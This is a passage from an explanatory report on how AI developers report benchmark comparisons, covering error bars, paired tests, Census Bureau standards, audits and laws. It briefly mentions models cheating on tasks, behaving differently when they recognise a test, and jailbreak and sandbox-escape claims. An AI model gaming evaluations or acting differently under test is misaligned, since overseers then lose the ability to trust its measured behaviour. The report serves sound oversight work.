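| Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5, cyber evaluations | Names of four tests | None | None |
| METR, time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | Tasks timed on skilled people | 95% interval, 5 to 40 hours | Results under three rules for cheating |
| AI Security Institute, two checkpoints of Mythos Preview | 10 attempts each | Exact counts, from which readers can calculate an interval | Simulated network, 32 steps |

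None of the four Anthropic passages gives the number of runs per model. Only the phrase "margin of error" suggests that anyone checked whether a difference could be due to chance.

METR's entry is the most useful of the six, although its result is the least precise. It gives an interval for sampling error and shows how much the estimate depends on the treatment of cheating, which is a nonsampling error. Because the Institute reports counts instead of percentages, readers can see that the numbers are too small to prove much.

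### Surveys of research papers

Two larger studies examined academic papers, which have more room for statistics than a launch page. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences up to 2024. Only 16.0% of them, about 71, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

*Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (Arawjo, 2026) cites this figure as the share of papers that conducted any statistical test. But the figure also includes papers that gave an error bar and tested nothing, so the share that conducted a test is at most 16% and probably lower.

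Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 conference papers for keywords, which left 2,189. A language model narrowed these to 522, and 29 experts made the final selection and answered a list of questions about each paper. Two reviewers read 46 of the papers independently. Their agreement was only moderate, with an average kappa of 0.524 over 30 questions. When a practice is rare, even a few mistakes can noticeably change its measured share. If reviewers correctly classified 95% of the papers that reported uncertainty and 95% of those that did not, a measured share of 16% would mean a true share of about 12%.

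The papers addressed nonsampling error more often, with 53.4% presenting evidence that their benchmark measured what they claimed. But only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling for any of their items, so a standard error for most of the others would have relied on Miller's hypothetical population.

As part of his work on model graders, Anand audited published papers, looking only at comparisons that a model grader had scored. Five search queries, fixed in advance, produced a list of 628 papers from 2024 to 2026. He drew 320 at random, coded 312 and found 227 that made such a comparison. The rates below describe those 227 papers, although the heading of his table gives the number as 92.

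| What the paper states | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Which model did the grading | 91.2% |
| Number of items | 70.0% |
| Any measure of uncertainty | 45.8% |
| Version of the grader | 38.8% |
| Whether the evaluation was repeated | 19.8% |
| Control for the order of the two answers | 15.9% |

A language model coded the papers and had to quote its evidence for each fact or answer that the paper did not state it. A model from another company then coded the same sample. The two coders agreed poorly on whether papers stated that they had repeated the evaluation (kappa 0.47), and put the share that did at 15% and 29%. To resolve this, one person coded 30 papers without seeing either model's answers. This person agreed with the original coder 88.0% of the time overall (kappa 0.73) and disagreed about repetition in only one paper (kappa 0.89), so Anand kept the original coder's figure.

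That check was sensible but small. The human coder found only five papers that stated whether the evaluation was repeated, and the original coder had identified all five. That result is compatible with the original coder catching as few as 55% of such papers, in which case the true share could be as high as 36%. The figure for uncertainty is even less settled, and Anand's abstract gives it as a range from 46% to 67%.

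The two studies cover different years, kinds of paper and questions, so their figures of 16% and 46% of papers do not show that reporting improved. Under the Census Bureau's conditions, the two percentages do not count as even an implied comparison.

Missing error bars can change conclusions. Anand found 17 papers that claimed an improvement on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that a model grader scores. The median improvement was 0.17 points after conversion to a 0-to-5 scale. He estimated that a difference must reach 0.54 points to be significant with 80 items and one grader, and all 17 improvements were smaller. His estimate comes from his own graders and a generic rubric, but MT-Bench's own rubric gave a threshold only about 8% lower on matched material, so a typical improvement would still fall below it.

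He also reports that claims were more reliable in papers that named both the grader and the number of items. The improvement exceeded the MT-Bench threshold in 14 of these 35 papers (40%), compared with 6 of the other 25 (24%). He trusts this comparison because the threshold was the same for both groups. But both groups are small, and an unpaired test gives a p-value of about 0.2.

### What error bars show

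When a chart has error bars, readers still need to know what they represent. A bar that extends one standard error to either side of the score is a 68% confidence interval, roughly half as long as a 95% interval. According to Arawjo, people read such bars as if they were almost certain to contain the true value. He noticed more error bars in developers' announcements in 2026 than before, which he welcomes, but he found most of them hard to interpret:

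| Publisher | What the bars or ± figures show | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Result of a bootstrap "within problems" | Gives the method but not the quantity |
| Google DeepMind, for a mathematics system | One standard error | Clear |
| Scale AI | Unknown | "Range", on the full leaderboard only |
| Epoch AI | One standard error | In two views of the data only |
| METR | 95% confidence interval | Clear, though the bars are faint |

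Arawjo concludes that almost all of these error bars are standard errors. This goes beyond his evidence for Anthropic and Scale AI, since he complains that nobody can tell what their bars represent.

Anthropic's label may point to a larger problem than the one Arawjo raises. Read literally, a bootstrap within problems resamples a model's answers to each problem and keeps the list of problems fixed. The bars would then show prediction noise but not data noise. For the earlier model that was certain on 300 of 500 items, a bar showing one standard error from this bootstrap after ten runs would be about a fifth as long as a 95% interval for the wider population of problems. Few readers of a launch page would realise that the bar covers only the listed problems.

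Many readers also use error bars to judge whether two scores differ, by checking for overlap. The result depends on the length of the bars. Suppose two scores have equal standard errors and their bars, each k standard errors long on either side, just touch. The scores are then 2k standard errors apart. If the correlation between the models' results is ρ, the difference divided by its own standard error is:

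$$z = k\sqrt{\frac{2}{1-\rho}}$$

The table gives the corresponding p-values for models that answered independent sets of items and for models that answered the same items with a correlation of 0.53, as A and B did.

| Bars that just touch | p-value, independent items | p-value, same items |
|---|---|---|
| One standard error | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 83% intervals | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| 90% intervals | 0.02 | 0.0007 |
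| 95% intervals | 0.006 | 0.00005 |

When two models answer independent sets of items, checking whether their error bars overlap is too weak a test if the bars show one standard error and too strict if they show 95% intervals. Intervals of 83% would be about right. If the models answer the same items, the right length also depends on the correlation between their scores, which error bars don't show.

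Arawjo advises developers to use 95% intervals and to label them. In his opening example, GPT-5.5 seems to be the clear winner when the bars show one standard error, but its bar overlaps the others when they show 95% intervals. The first chart was therefore misleading, although the models may not be equally good. He acknowledges in a footnote that models can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap slightly, but he considers the extra strictness of requiring no overlap arguably justified because benchmarks measure the underlying ability imperfectly.

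A stricter significance threshold is a poor way to allow for nonsampling error, because the extra margin it adds is a fixed multiple of the standard error and so shrinks as the benchmark grows. Widening the interval by a stated amount avoids this problem.

People also misread bar charts with error bars, according to a 2014 study by Correll and Gleicher that Arawjo describes. Participants judged values inside the coloured bar to be more likely than values the same distance above its top, because the bar looks like a container. They treated every value within the error bar as possible and every value outside it as ruled out. They drew more accurate conclusions from gradient plots, in which the colour fades beyond the 95% interval. Violin plots, whose width shows how plausible each value is, worked equally well.

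Correll and Gleicher based their fading on a distribution that assumes roughly normal data. Arawjo's version for AI scores drops this assumption by calculating extra intervals with whatever method produced the first interval. The colour is solid up to the limits of the 95% interval, falls to 20% strength at the 99% limits and almost disappears at the 99.9% limits.

Fading colours should reduce the cliff effect, but they still show one model at a time. A developer who claims that one model beats another should plot the difference between their scores, with its own interval and a line at zero. Readers then don't have to judge whether two intervals overlap, and the interval for the difference can account for the pairing.

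### Proposed reporting formats

Miller's format is the most exact about sampling error. Developers would list the number of items and clusters in each benchmark and put a standard error beside each score. For each pair of models, they would give the paired difference, its interval and the correlation between the two sets of results. The format does not cover nonsampling error. A developer could fill it in perfectly for GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 without telling readers that the score came from the harness with OpenAI's own features.

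NIST published a draft of AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, in January 2026 and accepted comments until the end of March. The practices are voluntary. In July, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science still linked to the draft, which suggests NIST had not yet published a final version.

*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, describes many of the NIST draft's provisions. The draft identifies the two sources of variation that Wang calls data noise and prediction noise. It recommends that evaluators consider publishing item-level results as well as totals, and treats the release of full transcripts as an emerging practice. It also warns that the statistical analysis may not account for factors such as prompt format, and includes a separate practice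 on qualifying claims.

The Princeton researchers want NIST to treat repeated runs as essential, whereas the draft presents the number of runs per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and precision. They used five runs per task in their own study of 14 models. They argue that users can plan around an agent that always fails the same tasks, but not around one that fails unpredictably. They also ask evaluators to report how severe the failures were, because an agent that returns an answer in the wrong format scores the same zero as one that deletes a company's database.

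The International Network asks evaluators to use the same graders and scoring rules for every model, and to check automatic grades against human judgements on a representative sample. It allows prompts to differ between models if the aim is to measure each model's best performance, but asks evaluators to record every change and its effect on the results.

The table compares these formats with the Census Bureau's standards. The Bureau's row again applies its rules by analogy.

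| Format | Sampling error | Nonsampling error |
|---|---|---|
| Miller | Items, clusters, standard errors, paired differences, correlations | Nothing |
| NIST draft | Analysis of both sources of variation; item-level results to be considered | Test settings, debugging, sensitivity to prompts, qualified claims |
| International Network | Power analysis when choosing items and numbers of runs | Risk of leaked items, checks of graders against people, record of prompt changes |
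| Census Bureau | Measure of uncertainty for every comparison, at one significance level | Planned indicators of each kind of error; a study of bias if too many responses are missing |

The International Network's guidance does not cover the interpretation of results, attempts to break safeguards, tests of agents, or tests of how a model tends to behave. The claims about jailbreaks and sandbox escapes in Anthropic's documents fall into these categories. A developer could therefore follow the guidance and still have no rule for wording its most important safety claims.

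### Cost, secrecy and readability

Repeated runs are expensive for long tasks, and the International Network accepts that evaluators have to balance statistical power against their budgets. A limited budget can explain a wide interval, but it doesn't justify leaving the interval out, because a developer can calculate a standard error and a paired test from results it already has. Stating that each model had one run also costs nothing.

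Repeating everything may not be the best use of money. Anand calculated how to divide a fixed number of gradings among items, graders and repeats. The best split on MT-Bench was 30 items with four graders for 120 gradings, and 108 items with ten graders for 1,080. In both cases, each grader marked each answer once.

Secrecy is a better reason to withhold a benchmark's questions than to withhold its results. Once the questions are public, they can leak into training data, and those about weapons or hacking may be dangerous in themselves. A developer could publish the four counts that a paired test needs without revealing anything about the questions. It could also publish the result for each question under a random number, with a code for the question's cluster, so that outsiders could calculate clustered standard errors without seeing the questions.

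Readability matters most in summaries and launch pages, where a dozen intervals would tire readers. The Census Bureau does not require intervals in abstracts either. But "1 point lower, not significant" is about as short as "slightly lower" or "broadly comparable" and much more informative. The developer can put the intervals in a table at the back of the system card, provided that the summary uses words such as "higher" and "comparable" according to a rule given in the card.

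### A launch claim rewritten

Anthropic calls Mythos 5.2 its most capable model for cybersecurity engineering. Help Net Security reports the supporting result from CVE Rediscovery, a benchmark of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards disabled, found 81.3%. The article describes the difference as a relative increase of 10.2%.

The same result could also appear as a lead of 8.3 percentage points or as 44% fewer missed vulnerabilities. Percentage points are the safest choice because readers can check them against the two scores.

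An unpaired calculation gives a 95% interval of 6.0 to 10.6 points. A paired interval requires the number of vulnerabilities that only one of the models found, but the totals limit what that number can be. Mythos 5.2 missed about 190 vulnerabilities and Opus 5.5 missed about 342. Even if they missed none of the same vulnerabilities, the paired interval for one run of each model would be 5.9 to 10.8 points, so pairing cannot overturn this result.

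Clustering is unlikely to overturn the lead either. Vulnerabilities in the same software project may resemble each other, which would increase the standard error, but it would have to be about 3.7 times as large for the lead to lose significance at the 5% level. With the correlation of 0.034 that Qiu estimated for SWE-bench Verified, that would happen only if all 1,829 vulnerabilities came from about five projects.

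Nonsampling error is the more serious concern. Because the vulnerabilities were already public, the models may have read about some of them in training, and the newer model may have read about more. Mythos 5.2's lead would no longer be significant if about 110 results, or 6% of the benchmark, wrongly favoured it. Random marking errors probably would not produce that many, but leaked items could.

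From the published figures, the claim could read as follows:

On a benchmark of 1,829 previously published vulnerabilities, Claude Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Claude Opus 5.5, with its safeguards disabled, found 81.3%, a difference of 8.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.0 to 10.6). The interval covers only sampling error and assumes that the vulnerabilities are independent. Either model may have seen some of them in training. If about 110 results wrongly favoured Mythos 5.2, correcting them would make the difference non-significant.

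The rewritten claim no longer ranks Mythos 5.2 above all of Anthropic's other models, because the result compares it with only one. Anthropic could strengthen the claim by adding the number of runs, the harness and effort setting for each model, and how many vulnerabilities each found that the other missed. The most useful addition would be separate scores for vulnerabilities made public after both models finished training.

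## Statistical review and independent audit of published results

A correction usually reaches fewer readers than the launch claim it corrects, so someone should catch unsupported comparisons before release. The US Census Bureau requires internal reviews for this purpose. AI developers have no such requirement, and outsiders can check their results only with the information and access the developers give them.

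### Review before release at the Census Bureau

The Census Bureau's *Statistical Quality Standard E3* requires several people to approve a publication before its release. The author's supervisor, division chief and associate director check the facts and compliance with the quality standards. A subject expert, normally from outside the author's branch, checks that the conclusions follow from the data. A manager responsible for research and methodology then reviews the statistics, even if the author believes the publication contains none. Only certain maps, and media releases without estimates or discussion of methods (such as publication timetables), can skip the statistical review.

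The statistical reviewer has to verify, among other things, that:

- correct tests support every comparison, whether direct or implied;
- the text conveys uncertainty appropriately;
- the account of assumptions and limitations is accurate;
- the methods and data support the conclusions.

The reviewer either approves the product or gives the author written instructions and then reviews the revised version. If the reviewer and author disagree, their supervisors resolve the dispute. The Census Bureau must also keep a record of the approvals. All these reviewers work for the Bureau, so this is not an independent audit. But a specific person can hold up a release because of a bad comparison, and the record shows who approved the release.

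The Census Bureau's *Statistical Quality Standard F1* covers products with serious data quality problems. Sampling error is serious if most of the key estimates have a coefficient of variation (the standard error divided by the estimate) above 30%. Nonsampling error is serious if, for example, fewer than 60% of households respond to a survey or fewer than 70% answer a key question, unless a study shows that the resulting bias is acceptable. Estimates that are inconsistent with what the Bureau already knows about the subject are also a serious problem.

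The Census Bureau can publish data with high sampling error, but the product must disclose the problem, advise caution and explain why the Bureau is releasing the data anyway. The rules for nonsampling error are stricter. A regular publication needs a waiver and must describe how the problem could affect the data. A council of senior statisticians at the Bureau reviews waiver requests and keeps an archive of them. The public can generally get a one-off product, such as a custom table, only on request, and it comes with a disclaimer advising against using the data for statements about the population or the economy.

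The Census Bureau wrote these limits for surveys, so applying them to AI is again only an analogy. A score of 80% on 500 items has a coefficient of variation of about 2%, well within the limit. But when the key estimate is a change, the Bureau applies the limit to the change. The key estimate in a launch announcement is usually one model's lead over another, so the limit would apply to the lead. Model A's lead over model B on the 500 bug reports was 3.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.8 points, so its coefficient of variation is 56%. To stay within 30%, a lead must be at least 3.3 times its standard error, which corresponds to a p-value of at most about 0.0009.

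That would be far too strict as a condition for publishing, and it makes no sense for claims of parity, because the coefficient grows without limit as the difference approaches zero. It is more reasonable as a condition for adding a warning, since a developer could still announce A's lead but would have to tell readers that the estimate is imprecise.

F1 also applies after release. If staff find a serious problem in a published product, the Census Bureau must alert the public immediately, even before anyone fully understands the problem, and update the notice later. In May 2026, Epoch AI similarly posted a notice about errors in FrontierMath before the corrected version was ready. A developer that finds a fault in a benchmark could post a notice listing the system cards and comparisons it affects.

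The Census Bureau's *Statistical Quality Standard F2* requires documentation that lets qualified users reproduce the results, as far as confidentiality allows. Its examples of what to publish include the sample design, the reasons for missing responses and the method for calculating variances. If confidentiality prevents full reproduction, users must still be able to assess the accuracy of the results. AI developers with secret test questions could do the same by publishing enough for outsiders to judge the precision of a score without seeing the questions. The Bureau's *Statistical Quality Standard S2* covers the retention of internal data and documents.

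### What developers say about their own review

No AI developer appears to have published a procedure stating who must check the comparisons in a system card and who can delay its release. Some developers describe their testing methods. Google, for instance, has published a separate methodology document with its recent Gemini models. But a description of the tests does not show whether anyone checked the wording of the summary against the results.

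The person who wrote OpenAI's post on the flaws of SWE-bench Verified has described the weeks before a launch as intense and sometimes chaotic. In a hypothetical example from the same person, a team plans ten runs of a benchmark, three fail because of infrastructure problems, and the team reports an average over five runs instead of repeating the test.

If a team averages only five of its seven valid runs, a reviewer should ask how it chose them, because the published average won't show this. If the team kept the earliest five, the average is sound. If it dropped the two lowest scores, the average is too high, by about 0.6 points when single-run scores have a standard deviation of 1.4 points.

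Developers disclose somewhat more about outside testers. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, xAI said it had commissioned external safety tests but did not name the evaluators. It said it had let outsiders use a model version without the usual safety training and filters, in one case for more than five weeks. It also said the version it released was the one that had undergone the final safety tests. These details matter for an audit, but they are the company's own statements.

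### What an auditor can find with each kind of access

The table lists the errors an auditor can find with four levels of access. Each level includes the access in the rows above it.

| Access | Errors the auditor can find | Errors that stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Published scores only | Impossible figures; claims that the scores cannot support | Most nonsampling errors |
| Item-level results | Missing or duplicated items; ignored clusters; the wrong significance test | Wrong marks; answers that the model looked up |
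| Outputs and grading code | Faulty answer keys and tests; biased graders; visible cheating | Effects of the harness; most memorised answers |
| The model itself | Effects of harness and prompts; scores that fall on new items; a released model that differs from the tested one | Unreported runs and benchmarks; behaviour that changes when the model recognises a test |

An auditor who has only the published scores can start by checking that those scores are possible. One run on 500 items can give 80.0% or 80.2%, but not 80.1%. A developer that publishes 80.1% must have averaged several runs, left out some items or made a mistake. The auditor can then do an unpaired test, which gives a p-value of 0.22 for models A and B, so the auditor would ask for better evidence before accepting that A is better at fixing bugs.

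Item-level results provide some of that evidence. The auditor recalculates both scores, confirms that both models attempted the same items and does a paired test, which lowers the p-value to 0.07. If the items come in groups, the auditor corrects for clustering. The auditor can also look for leaked items by comparing scores on bug reports published before and after the models' training ended. A sharp drop in A's score on the newer reports would suggest leakage, but those reports might just be harder. Testing an older model whose training ended before any of the reports appeared would help distinguish the two explanations.

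An auditor who has the outputs and grading code reruns the grader on those outputs to see whether it reproduces the published marks. Experts then read a random sample of the outputs without knowing which model wrote each one. The sample must include passes as well as failures, since correcting a few wrongly marked passes can overturn a narrow lead. The auditor should draw the sample, because a developer could choose outputs that make the grading look reliable.

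An auditor who has the model can repeat the test under the developer's conditions and then change one thing at a time, such as the harness, the effort setting or internet access. Running the model on new items of the same kind can also expose a score inflated by leakage or selection, but only if the inflation is large. In the earlier example of the best of ten equally good variants, the published score was about 3 points too high on average. If an auditor tested that model on an equally large set of new items, the fall in its score would be significant at the 5% level only about 15% of the time.

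To find out how many variants, runs or benchmarks the developer tried and left out, an auditor needs the developer's analysis plan and a complete log of its evaluations, because access to the model does not reveal this. With those records alone, the auditor could detect selective reporting but could not measure the effect of the harness, so a full audit requires both the records and access to the model.

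### Reruns of published results

Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, test many models after release. Government institutes also run tests, sometimes before release. The UK government's AI Security Institute argues that independent evaluations can give a fuller picture of a model's capabilities, safeguards and risks than developers may get on their own. Independent tests make it easier to compare companies, but the tables published at a model's launch still mostly contain the developer's own figures.

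The Center for AI Safety's results on SWE-bench Pro include one score that was close to the developer's figure and one that was not. If the developer's result and the rerun are treated as independent results on 731 tasks, the differences are:

| Model | Developer's score | Rerun | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4% | 56.7% | +3.3 points | −1.8 to 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7% | 50.5% | −7.2 points | −12.3 to −2.1 |

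The rerun is compatible with Anthropic's figure for Opus 4.6 but doesn't closely confirm it, because the true difference could be as large as 8 points. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the rerun and OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.4. However, the Center used a different harness and blocked access to GitHub, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI misreported its result.

Epoch AI found a larger discrepancy in April 2025. OpenAI had announced in December 2024 that its o3 model scored over 25% on FrontierMath, but the released model scored about 10% in Epoch AI's test. The 15-point gap is about four standard errors, given 180 problems in one test and 290 in the other. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, more computing power or a different set of problems. The released model also differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December. Both scores could therefore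 be accurate, but customers could not rely on the released model to score 25%.

A rerun that is meant to confirm a developer's figure therefore needs an equivalence margin, fixed before the test.

### Withheld data and outside testing of every release

NIST (2026) launched its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) in July as a voluntary programme that tests models on data their developers cannot see. Outside organisations can contribute datasets and tasks, and developers can submit models. NIST runs the tests and publishes each model's name and score with measures of uncertainty.

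The programme is still small. It started with three tests and results from a single model, though NIST hopes to offer hundreds of tests. The initial subjects are quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics and events in videos. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports an early focus on models that process images or video as well as text. According to NIST's *FAQs*, nobody should expect similar performance on new data or tasks. The results therefore cannot yet support or refute most launch claims about programming or safety.

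Withholding the data makes it much harder for a developer to train on the test, but also makes it harder for outsiders to find errors in the answers. FrontierMath, a mostly unpublished benchmark, had fatal errors in about a third of its problems. A programme with secret data needs outside experts to check the answer keys under confidentiality agreements. AITE is also voluntary, so a developer that expects a poor result can stay away, and the leaderboard ranks only the models submitted.

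In 2026, the person who wrote OpenAI's SWE-bench Verified post proposed a broader scheme in which outside bodies would run all the benchmarks reported with a new model. At least a week before launch, a company would give the tester access to a near-final version and say which benchmarks it wanted. The tester would use a standard method and commit to publishing the results on launch day. If the company wanted its own harness used, the tester would report scores from both. Companies, governments and donors would share the funding, and companies would have no seats on the testers' boards. Until such bodies exist, the writer suggests that companies agree on common methods and publish a joint report on current and older models.

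Independent testing would solve many of the problems with harnesses and changing methods, and the tester could publish paired comparisons because it would have every model's item-level results. But the company would still choose the benchmarks. If it requested only those on which it expected to do well, the results as a whole would be biased even though each score was measured independently. A fixed core list for every company, with optional extras, would be better. The tester would also have to check that the released model matched the one it tested, which the author admits is difficult.

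The author cites Euro NCAP, which has published independent crash-test ratings for cars since 1997. Manufacturers at first complained that no car could earn the top rating, but Volvo earned it five months later. The comparison is encouraging, but AI models, unlike cars, can memorise test items. AI testers therefore need a continuing supply of new items, which would make their work harder to standardise.

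### What the law requires in late 2026

None of the main rules prescribes a particular statistical test for saying that one model is better than another.

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the accompanying code of practice as a voluntary tool to help companies comply. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the safety and security commitments. Developers who sign the code must give the EU's AI Office their evaluation results and explain how they ran and scored the tests.

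The code requires evaluations to meet scientific standards. METR (2025) published framework text based on the code that lists three of these: internal validity (the result is right for the conditions tested), external validity (it holds elsewhere) and reproducibility. A developer could hardly show these without some statistical analysis. But the code's measures on conducting and reporting evaluations don't specify a significance level or require confidence intervals, and they allow a developer to describe a risk in words such as "moderate". The developer must also leave a safety margin that accounts for uncertainty in its assessments, but the code doesn't specify how to calculate it.

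Samwald and colleagues also require at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples are enough to illustrate a test, but too few to establish how accurate the grading is. If 10% of the marks were wrong, there would be a 59% chance that five samples included no wrong marks. An auditor would need 29 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and should whenever a safety decision depends on the grading.

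AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* notes that signatories must also use qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one that already meets the code's requirements or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator.

Illinois has the first US law that requires outside audits of AI developers. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit duty applies to frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Annual audits begin in 2028 under the engrossed bill, a version from before final passage (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

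The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the Illinois law, including whether it follows its own published safety framework. The report must describe any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls and explain how the auditor did the work. The law does not require the auditor to rerun a benchmark or test a difference between scores. A developer could pass the audit with a framework that accepts small tests without confidence intervals.

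The same bill bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. An auditor could therefore have grounds to question a claim that a model is below a dangerous threshold if the confidence interval extends well above that threshold. A claim that a model is the best at programming would normally fall outside the ban.

Advertising law covers those commercial claims. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for objective claims before making them. A company whose advertisement refers to a certain level of evidence, such as tests, must have at least that evidence. Whether a basis is reasonable depends partly on the consequences of a false claim, the cost of getting evidence and what experts would consider adequate. The FTC has no general rule requiring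 a p-value below 0.05, but experts might well consider a lead on 89 tasks inadequate support for "better at programming".

In 2025 the FTC applied this requirement to Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said independent testing had found the detector only 53% accurate on general content. Workado had trained it mainly on academic writing, so the problem was coverage, which a significance test on more academic texts would not have revealed.

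More audit rules may follow. DLA Piper (2026) describes a federal discussion draft under which the government would license and oversee organisations that audit large developers, and a Virginia law that requires a study of a similar system. How much either would improve comparative claims depends on whether auditors examine test results or only check that developers followed their procedures.

### Cost, leaks, dependence and speed

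Full reruns can be expensive, especially for agents that work on each task for hours, but much of an audit costs little. An auditor with item-level results can do a paired test in seconds. Checking answers takes longer. Dan and colleagues' repair of SWE-bench Pro took engineers a little over half an hour for each original task. At that rate, checking 100 tasks would take about 55 hours. That seems a reasonable amount of work for a headline claim by a large developer, though not for every figure in a system card. The Census Bureau expects managers to weigh a product's importance against budget and schedule when deciding how to meet the bureau's standards. Developers could similarly prioritize comparisons in the summary and results used to decide whether a model needs safeguards.

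Leakage is a serious risk when an auditor sends private questions to a model on the developer's computers, because the developer could record the questions and use them in training. xAI told the Future of Life Institute that it neither logs nor keeps evaluators' inputs and outputs, and the EU code bars signatories from training on them without permission. Outsiders cannot easily verify such promises. Running the model on the auditor's computers protects the questions better but exposes the model, the developer's most valuable property, to theft. NIST protects both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a category of sensitive government information. Where neither side will hand over its material, the auditor can use each question only once but must then write new ones.

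Auditors may also depend on the companies they check. xAI said that evaluators could publish independently only after company review or possible redaction. If a company can remove unfavourable findings, the published reports are a biased sample of what its evaluators found. Samwald and colleagues generally allow a developer to delay publication by no more than 30 business days when independent evaluators study a model after release. The Illinois General Assembly bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and bars fees that depend on the findings, but it lets the developer choose and pay the auditor, who may hope to be hired again. Having a public body assign auditors and pay them from a common fund would remove most of the incentive to please the developer.

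Rules for official surveys could also suit AI developers that release models every few weeks. The Census Bureau applies its rules on non-significant changes even to news releases on monthly economic indicators. Staff can meet these short deadlines because they settle the methods and wording beforehand. An AI developer could likewise fix its benchmarks, harness, tests and significance level before training ends, and then only fill in the results.

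If expert re-marking and outside reruns can't be finished before a launch, the developer can label the comparison as preliminary, give a date for the full results and publish any correction as prominently as the original claim. But the review of a test that decides whether a model is safe to release should finish before the launch, because a later correction cannot undo harm that users have already caused with the model.
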